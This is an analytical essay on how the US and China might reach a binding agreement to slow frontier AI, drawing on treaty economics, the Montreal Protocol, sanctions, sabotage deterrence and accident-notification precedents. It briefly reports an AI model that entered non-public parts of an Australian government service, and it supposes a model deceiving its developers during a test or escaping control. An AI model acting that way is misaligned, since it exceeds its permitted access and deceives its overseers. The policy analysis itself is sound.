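In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett argued that how many countries need to cooperate depends on how their efforts combine. Climate change depends on total emissions, so a group of large emitters can do a lot of good even if others stay out. But every country had to eliminate smallpox, because the virus could spread again from any country that still had it. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay for vaccination because their own safety depended on eliminating the virus everywhere.

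AI resembles smallpox in that one uncontrolled system could harm everyone. In the worked example, the probability of catastrophe is 0.20 if both states race, 0.15 if only one does, and zero if neither does. Three-quarters of the reduction therefore comes when the second state holds back.

A country can't produce a frontier model without the chips to train it. At present, only the United States and China would have to slow down. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, would mainly have to refuse to supply anyone who stayed out of the agreement. More countries will need to take part as better methods reduce the number of chips required to train a dangerous model.

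### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett asked how many countries would join a treaty that any of them could leave. In his model, members do what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

On the potholed lane, each of ten households can spend $100 on repairs that bring every household $30 of benefit. Three households wouldn't form a coalition, because each $100 spent would bring them only $90 between them. Four would, because each $100 would bring them $120 between them. When all four pay, each member gets $30 from each of the four payments, or $120 in total, and comes out $20 ahead. If one left, the other three would stop paying and it would lose its $20, so it stays. A fifth household stays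 out because it already gets $120 without paying, and would be left with only $50 after paying its share if it joined.

Changing the value of the repairs changes the size of the coalition:

| Benefit to each household from each $100 of repairs | Households that join | Total gain if all ten paid | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | 10 | $100 | $100 |
| $30 | 4 | $2,000 | $800 |
| $60 | 2 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

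Barrett found that voluntary treaties attract many members mainly when full cooperation would improve little on what countries would do anyway. The same pattern appears when ten households decide whether to pay for shared repairs. When there is hardly anything to gain, the coalition is worthwhile only if every household joins, so they all do. When the repairs are very valuable, two households will pay for them even if nobody else does, so the other eight can stay out.

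This is less discouraging for AI than it first seems. If an agreement needs only two states, neither can leave without ending it. The harder problem is that one state may gain power over the other by leaving.

### How treaties attract more members

A treaty can require a minimum number of members before it takes effect. If all ten households had to sign before anyone paid, each would know that refusing meant losing its $200 gain. But the threat to abandon the repairs isn't entirely believable, because if one household refused, the other nine would still gain $170 each by going ahead. The household that refused would then get $270 of benefit without paying.

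Payments help when countries differ in how much they gain. Suppose one household has no car and gains nothing from the repairs. Its $100 of work would still bring the other nine a total of $270 in benefits. If they paid it $110 to take part, everyone would be better off.

Trade measures make staying out more expensive. Suppose households that pay refuse to do business with those that don't, which costs a non-payer $12 for each household that has paid. Refusing saves a household $70, because it keeps its $100 but loses $30 of benefit. Once six others have paid, refusing costs $72 in lost business, so paying is better. If the agreement takes effect only when seven households have signed, none of them risks paying too early, and the remaining three have a good reason to join.

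### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits gases that damage the ozone layer, used all three methods. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption of the gases, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing the gases from countries that hadn't joined, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers as more countries joined. Taiwan could not join because it isn't a member of the United Nations, but it reduced its use of the gases to avoid the restrictions.

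China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases. They used little of these gases per person, expected to need many more refrigerators, and objected to paying for damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. It began with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also had ten more years to comply.

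The Montreal Protocol had an unusual advantage because the United States, the largest consumer of the chemicals it controlled, had good reason to act alone, so the treaty mainly had to bring in other countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country adopted them, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. With the protocol, the benefits would be about $3.6 trillion. Another advantage was that industry could sell substitutes. But the CFC-11 violation later showed that a country could join without all of its companies complying.

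For AI, the closest equivalent to the protocol's trade measures would be to sell advanced chips only to countries that admit inspectors. Most countries can't make these chips, so they would have a reason to join. This could stop restricted work from moving to countries in the Middle East or Southeast Asia. It would have much less influence over China, which makes its own AI chips, though fewer and less capable ones.

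### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus generalised the idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A uniform tariff is simpler than one based on the emissions from making each product, and harder to avoid. It also costs members little to impose, since a small tariff can lower the price that foreign sellers receive, which makes the threat more believable than most sanctions.

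Suppose a country exports $200 billion of goods a year to club members. A 3% tariff would cost it up to $6 billion, so it would join if the club's climate policy cost it $4 billion but not if it cost $20 billion. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions and found that, without a tariff, no effective coalition was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff didn't bring them all in.

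A small tariff could therefore offset the gain of 1 from staying out for the ruler who counts only 40% of the harm, but no ordinary tariff could offset the gain of 91 if racing alone won 100. Events in 2025 suggest that China's government will accept heavy economic losses when it thinks important interests are at stake. In April the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons, and the two governments lowered the tariffs in May.

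### Democracies first

Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate with each other while denying China the means to catch up, and that they negotiate from a position of strength. In November he suggested that American legislation should limit how quickly AI systems may improve their successors, which would give legal force to the coordination among democracies.

The slowdown would last only as long as the American lead. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month each month and disappears after two years. A six-month lead would disappear after one year. But if export controls slow the Chinese companies to three quarters of full speed, the 12-month lead lasts four years. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that besides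 withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, Amodei wants to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones without permission and to improve security at American companies.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the US lead in AI at several months or more and attributes it partly to Chinese companies' lack of compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports Anthropic's view that closing loopholes in export controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

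The best argument for this approach is that evenly matched rivals may have no room to be cautious. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the United States and China were level at every stage, both would have good economic and military reasons to keep going unless they saw very strong evidence of danger. A lead gives one side time to look for such evidence without falling behind. Export controls also work without the consent of China's government, and a shortage of chips constrains its leaders whether or not they care about their citizens, even though voters can't remove them.

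Export controls give China no reason to slow down if the United States intends to keep them whatever happens. Amodei proposes "holding the line on export controls" during the talks, so their purpose is to protect the American lead, not to offer China relief in return for complying. If China expected to remain behind either way, it would do better to build its own chips than to sign an agreement.

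China has already begun to do so. The controls may also strengthen the government's hold over its companies. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that Chinese companies cut off from foreign technology depend more on state resources, and so have more reason to follow the government's priorities. If Sun is right, controls weaken one of the few groups in China that could have its own interest in an agreement.

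The approach also depends on allies. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its partners ran a committee called CoCom to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Members repeatedly disagreed about what to ban, and in the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that such controls are harder to design against China. Unlike the Soviet Union, which bought little from the West, China is a major customer of many of the companies that would have to stop selling.

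### Why China objects to second place

Chinese commentators have noticed the tension in Amodei's plan. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, published *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), its version of a report in China's *Global Times*. It quotes Amodei's claim that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic wanted to protect itself from cheaper Chinese models. *Global Times* belongs to the Communist Party, so these quotations are better evidence of the position Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what Chinese experts say in private.

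State television set out two conditions for talks in late August. It asked the United States to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition" and show that any rules would apply equally to its own companies.

Part of the objection is about what happened to the Soviet Union after it accepted limits. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

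China has refused to accept a lower rank before. In 1963 it denounced the treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground as a fraud meant to preserve the existing powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers.

States sometimes accept an inferior position. Under a 1922 treaty, Japan could have only three tonnes of large warships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. In return, the two larger powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan stayed within the treaty for more than a decade, but its navy and nationalist politicians came to see the ratio as a humiliation, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. A pause in AI development might survive such resentment for a few years, but an indefinite pause would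 have to hold even after China became strong enough to demand better terms.

American policy has given China grounds for suspicion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington's general concern about misuse of AI became a policy of slowing China's progress, which led to sweeping export controls in October 2022. Hostile language about China may also make agreement harder in democracies. A policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat.

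### Threatening trade

Goldstein and Salib accept that China will reject permanent second place. They propose that the United States threaten to restrict trade with China unless both countries agree to slow AI development. Unlike Amodei's controls, these restrictions would be conditional, so China could avoid them by agreeing.

Such a threat could succeed in the worked example, where the ruler counts 40% of the harm from a catastrophe and values an open race at −12 and equal restraint at 0. If the ruler values an agreement that leaves the country permanently behind at −20, the ruler prefers the race, and a threat must make refusal worse by more than 8 to change that. But if the ruler also counts only 40% of the harm that trade restrictions do to the country, that harm must exceed 20, so weak accountability means that much harsher restrictions are needed in this case. The threat would be unnecessary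 if the ruler were offered terms that the ruler valued at −10. It would also be unnecessary if the ruler were convinced to count all of the harm from a catastrophe, because the race would then be worth −30.

Restrictions can also strengthen the ruler they are meant to hurt. A leader with a small winning coalition can protect its members and let everyone else bear the shortages. Iraqis depended on food rations that Saddam Hussein's government distributed during the sanctions of the 1990s. When the United Nations let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, the government collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks.

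China's leaders aren't indifferent to public discontent, though. They abandoned their strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, weeks after protests in several cities and while the economy was suffering. The Communist Party also relies on growth and jobs for public support. Still, for each dollar of damage, restricting goods that the government itself wants, such as advanced chips, would probably put more pressure on its leaders than a tariff on toys or clothing.

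Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues examined about 200 cases of sanctions and judged only about a third at least partly successful. Sanctions succeeded more often when the demand was small. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that adversaries concede the least because they expect further conflict and fear that giving way now will weaken them later. That fear would be strong in a dispute over a technology that might decide which state is more powerful.

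A threat to restrict trade also has to be believable, and China can retaliate. It controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a prize-winning student essay. Bresnick writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that Chinese restrictions on these exports alarmed the Trump administration so much that it sought a truce over technology. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) adds that the administration held back from answering Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls because it feared upsetting that truce. If it wouldn't risk the truce over spying, it would struggle to persuade Beijing that it would do so over an AI slowdown that its own president opposes.

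Accountability to voters makes the United States more vulnerable to trade pressure. When China stopped buying American soybeans during the 2025 trade dispute, farmers complained to politicians who needed their votes. An elected government may have to give in sooner than an unelected one, even if its economy depends less on trade.

The proposal would be more credible if Congress and American allies agreed to the conditions in advance and the restrictions increased in steps. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes American policy as undecided between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. Trade throttling would need some of both, because the restrictions have to hurt China if it refuses and end if it agrees. Bargaining over trade and AI together is at least possible. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported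 that in September the American and Chinese governments announced an AI safety channel alongside further work on tariff cuts.

### Sharing the gains

Goldstein and Salib proposed a partnership a year and a half before they proposed threatening trade. Their paper *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) argues that disarmament suits nuclear weapons better than AI. Building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up medical discoveries and economic growth. AI models can also be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country can let its rival catch up instantly and still keep its own model.

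Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, because a country that only promised to share its best model could secretly keep a better one. Both governments would put their AI investment into the joint laboratory so that it had the best researchers and the most compute in the world. The laboratory would make one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the compute used to run the models roughly equally, because a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies as the other would still be far more powerful.

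Sharing removes the reason to race instead of punishing states for racing. In the worked example, suppose sharing reduces the advantage of winning from 10 to 0. Racing then brings a state only extra danger, so the state does better to hold back whatever its rival does, even if its ruler counts very little of that danger. Of the strategies considered here, sharing does the most to solve the problem that weak accountability creates.

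But the result lasts only while neither government can secretly outperform the laboratory. Each would have the laboratory's latest methods and model, an excellent starting point for a breakout. The United States would also give up a large advantage, since Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If the two countries divided all their compute equally, the United States would hand over 40 of every 90 units it now controls. In Gan's model, equal compute leaves much less time to respond to a violation. The laboratory wouldn't necessarily be slow, either. Goldstein and Salib expect it to be more careful because neither side would fear falling behind, but it would also have unprecedented resources and instructions to stay ahead of everyone else.

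Weak accountability makes it uncertain who would benefit from China's share. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have argued that leaders with small winning coalitions sell policy concessions cheaply, because a modest payment is enough to reward a few supporters. Payment is therefore a promising way to obtain a ruler's consent, but it is unlikely to help citizens much. Providing a powerful AI model could be worse than providing cash that ends up in private accounts, because the model could replace the police and censors whose cooperation the ruler needs. An agreement could instead pay for things that are harder to divert, such as medicines, or share access to a model that runs in jointly guarded data centres. It could also pay in instalments, so that a government that shut out inspectors would lose the remaining payments.

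### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would perish.

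Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that corrupt a training run. If those failed, a rival could openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. To keep this from causing a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

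The threat is attractive because it targets the AI project itself. Trade restrictions lose force when a ruler can pass the cost on to citizens, but a ruler can't pass on the loss of the AI system that was supposed to bring dominance. The threat also doesn't depend on anyone believing the ruler's promises.

The more a ruler would gain by racing alone, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter the attempt. Suppose sabotage stops a project early enough to prevent both the victory and the danger, and the ruler loses 2 in wasted investment. The ruler who would gain 1 by racing alone is deterred if the chance of successful sabotage exceeds one third. If racing alone won 100, the chance would have to exceed about 98%. Deterrence is therefore hardest when the prize is very large, which is the case Hendrycks and colleagues worry about most.

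Past sabotage has fallen well short of that standard. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 ended one route to an Iraqi bomb, but Iraq then pursued enrichment in secret. An AI project might be easier to disrupt because it depends on a few enormous data centres. However, its developers could resume work from a copy of the model, and methods that need fewer chips would make the project easier to hide.

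Attackers would also have to recognise a bid for dominance. The same data centre can train a commercial model or a military one, so a government that relied on intelligence might attack too soon or too late. This mistake would be more likely under a badly informed ruler whose officials feared bringing bad news. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning of Chinese action against Taiwan or American AI projects if Beijing believed that American companies were close to human-level AI. On this reasoning, a large American lead could convince China that it was running out of time to act. Goldstein and Salib note that experts sharply disagree about whether a state could disable a rival's AI by force without starting a full-scale war.

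Even reliable sabotage would leave much of the danger. A state could stay below the level that provokes an attack and still build a system that could help with biological weapons or escape control. The threat of sabotage could support an agreement by making breakout less attractive, as the exposed data centres in Plan A are meant to do, but states would still need guidance on how to develop AI safely in the meantime.

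### Shared interest without trust

These strategies differ in how much they assume about what China's government wants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends strong pressure and narrow talks because it sees little willingness in China to make and keep serious commitments on AI safety. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that the two governments need a common interest in avoiding loss of control but don't need to trust each other.

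According to the Center for American Progress, the Chinese Communist Party's central interest is staying in power, and an uncontrolled AI system that caused chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably fears an American system more than a Chinese one, because it thinks it can manage Chinese companies. President Xi has said publicly that AI must always remain under human control, but such statements are easy to make and don't show how much he would give up for that aim.

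Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If each government races only because it expects the other to, they are in a stag hunt, and better information about each other's intentions could change what both do. The Center for American Progress also thinks the United States has already gone a long way towards meeting China's demand for equal rules, because it has restricted the release of some American models but not Chinese open models. But much of the American system is secret, so Beijing can't easily confirm how strict it is.

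A common interest makes an agreement worth negotiating, but it doesn't ensure that either side will keep it. Inspections tied to a modest penalty, or to payments that stop after a violation, could remove the small gain the ruler in the example would get from cheating. These measures wouldn't need to be nearly as severe as the pressure required to make China accept permanent second place.

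## From talks to binding obligations

American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2024. By December 2026 their governments had agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warnings about incidents, but they had not agreed to slow AI development. An agreement with inspections and penalties would require much more of both governments.

### Degrees of commitment

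The table runs from the weakest kind of commitment to the strongest.

| Degree | What governments promise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | To share an aim | In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| Information channel | To pass on messages or warnings | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Political commitment | To do something specific, without a legal duty | In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons |
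| Treaty | To do something specific, as a legal duty | The Biological Weapons Convention |
| Treaty with inspection and penalties | The same, with checks and agreed consequences | The Chemical Weapons Convention |

Legally binding agreements are not always better enforced than political ones. The United States regarded the Iran nuclear deal as only a political commitment, yet Iran had more reason to fear being caught violating it than the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty without inspectors.

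Even if a treaty has penalties, they may not hurt a violator much. After inspectors concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended the country's voting rights in 2021, which was a minor penalty for a government fighting to survive.

### What "binding" means between great powers

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), states must carry out their treaties in good faith and can't use their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to. If one party seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or end it. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts most of its rules.

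International courts can hear a case only if the states involved have consented in some way, and they can't force a great power to obey. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016, China rejected an arbitration tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Accountability to citizens made no obvious difference to how the two governments treated rulings against them.

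A legal duty still has some effect, because other states can respond to a breach in ways that would otherwise be unlawful, and they will probably find more support for doing so. Government lawyers, judges and legislators can also object to a breach, but this depends on domestic accountability, because they must be able to oppose the leadership safely. A treaty is therefore a somewhat stronger commitment for a government with independent courts than for one without them, and inspections and penalties have to make up the difference.

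### Why governments choose informal agreements

The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that governments often choose informal agreements because they are quick, need no ratification, attract less attention and are easy to change. On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev responded eight days later, whereas the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had taken nine years to negotiate. But nobody had the right to check the 1991 promises, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping them.

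Speed matters for AI because both the technology and the time available to respond to a breakout can change within months. A limit on computing power that made sense when negotiations began might be out of date by the time the US Senate voted on it. An informal agreement can be faster, but it is also easier to abandon, and a government may choose one because it doesn't want to be bound.

A treaty can combine a fixed duty with details that are easy to change. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority of members can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another ratification. An AI treaty could do the same with its computing limits, as long as the United States and China each had a veto, since neither would let a majority of other countries set limits for it.

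### What the United States and China have agreed

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. China Focus calls this more than the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in 15 years, but this overlooks the climate targets they announced together in 2014. The Lima promise was a statement of intent that neither defined human control nor gave either side a way to check the other's compliance. Both governments probably gave up little by making it, since neither seems to have wanted software to make that decision.

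After the first official dialogue on AI, the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another, a gap that Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

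In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks did not cover chip export controls. The talks took place alongside trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry describing the AI dialogue as the first under the two countries' trade consultations.

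Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced two official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has almost the same wording but uses "AI". Both promised another exchange and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans expected the exchange by November and the Chinese expected it in November. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, although Fortune reported that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

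Trump soon reversed his support for cooperation, as The Star reported on 2 October, days after Xi left, in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He had earlier dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China compete. But he did not cancel the talks. According to Sputnik, Bessent said in November that the United States had begun a new round of dialogue with China on Trump's instructions and was setting up the incident channel.

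Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific safety measure in its account.

The next day, Bessent described a further understanding. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview he limited this to a "major military operation" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it rests on his account, and neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military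 AI*, 2026). "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" promised in Lima, because an officer who approved a hundred AI-selected targets in a few minutes would be involved in the decision without controlling much of it.

It isn't clear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a result by early December, though officials may have met privately. Bessent had wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, which China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention.

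### A channel without rules

The incident channel could become more useful than these statements, but only if both sides decide when and how to use it. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

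A channel is also useless if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. A government that refuses contact to show anger will be hardest to reach in a crisis, when contact is urgent.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union went beyond their hotline and signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. It required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and risk starting a war. It also required each to avoid actions during such an incident that the other might misread. An equivalent for AI might require a warning within hours if a developer lost control of a system that could attack foreign computers.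 It could name an office in each country that must answer at any hour, and the two offices could run regular drills.

### China's proposals and the United Nations

China has proposed much wider cooperation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for the United Nations to have a central role. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a clear reference to American export controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai.

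Chinese officials repeated these themes as the 2026 talks continued. In September, Xinhua quoted the foreign ministry as promising to continue the dialogue with Washington while supporting a central role for the UN. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

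The UN's process is mostly about information and discussion. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first full meeting was planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel can assess evidence but can't tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Trump administration has rejected having international bodies govern AI.

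China, the less accountable government, has therefore shown more enthusiasm for global rules than the United States, but that is weak evidence that it would obey demanding ones. Its main proposals include neither a limit on training nor inspections of data centres. They would also give China influence over rules that the United States might otherwise write with its allies. Having both countries declare their large data centres, as Barnett suggests, would be a low-risk test of Beijing's sincerity.

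### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump announced on 29 September 2026, is a promise by companies, so it doesn't commit the United States to anything. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump compared it to "a constitution", while Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

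Past pledges give some idea of what to expect. In 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined 16 of these companies in 2025 and found public evidence for only about half of the criteria on average. The companies scored particularly badly on protecting model weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can take little reassurance from promises they can't check.

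According to China Focus, leading Chinese developers have signed a similar voluntary pledge. The main difference is how companies can be held to their pledges. In the United States, journalists can publish evidence that a company broke its pledge, investors can sue if it misled them, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to consumers. Congress could also turn the accord's terms into law. Chinese regulators can punish a company faster, but independent critics can't easily make them act.

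Domestic accountability can strengthen a promise after companies have made it, at least when the promise is specific, such as one to use outside evaluators.

### What Chernobyl changed

The Soviet Union's response to the Chernobyl disaster shows when a secretive government will report an accident. In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak complex in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The wind carried most of the radioactive material over Soviet territory, and the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

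Chernobyl was much harder to hide. A reactor exploded there on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government at first told neither its neighbours nor most of its own people. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television broadcast a brief statement that evening. Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May, when he called for an international system of early warning.

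Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. If an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border, a member must immediately notify the countries that might be affected. The notice must include the time, place and nature of the accident. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Members can refuse to let an international court settle disputes, as China and the Soviet Union did.

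An example shows why the Soviet Union might accept such a duty. Suppose a government loses 10 points through embarrassment if it reports an accident, and 30 points if it hides the accident and other countries find out. It does better to report if the chance of discovery is above one third. If reporting also brings foreign help worth 4 points, the threshold falls to one fifth. After Chernobyl, Soviet leaders knew that foreign instruments would detect a large release almost immediately, so they gave up little by promising to report one.

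Smaller accidents and military ones remained easier to conceal. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from Mayak, but Russia denied any accident there. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the convention may not have required a report. In 2019, an explosion during a Russian weapons test killed at least five nuclear specialists. Several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad soon afterwards.

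Disease reporting has a rule that addresses this weakness. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, the World Health Organization (WHO) can act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked China for information the next day. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, but the rule gave the WHO no way to make them share everything they knew. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before anyone published its genome on 11 January.

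Some AI incidents would be detectable abroad, as Chernobyl was. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If a Chinese model did the same to an American agency, the agency might find traces of it. But a model that deceived its developers during a test would leave no sign outside the lab, even if that incident was a more important warning.

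Reporting an AI incident quickly could also prevent retaliation, which was not a reason to report the Chernobyl accident. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. But a dishonest government might order an attack and then blame a runaway model, so the receiving side would need technical evidence, such as the system's activity logs, before it could trust the explanation.

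### The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The fullest treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, a halt that could last decades, but keep existing AI available. Scher and colleagues would accept the loss of useful AI systems and of the American lead because they consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable.

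Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions, and every country would eventually take part. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

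The draft limits the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. These limits are strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the maximum.

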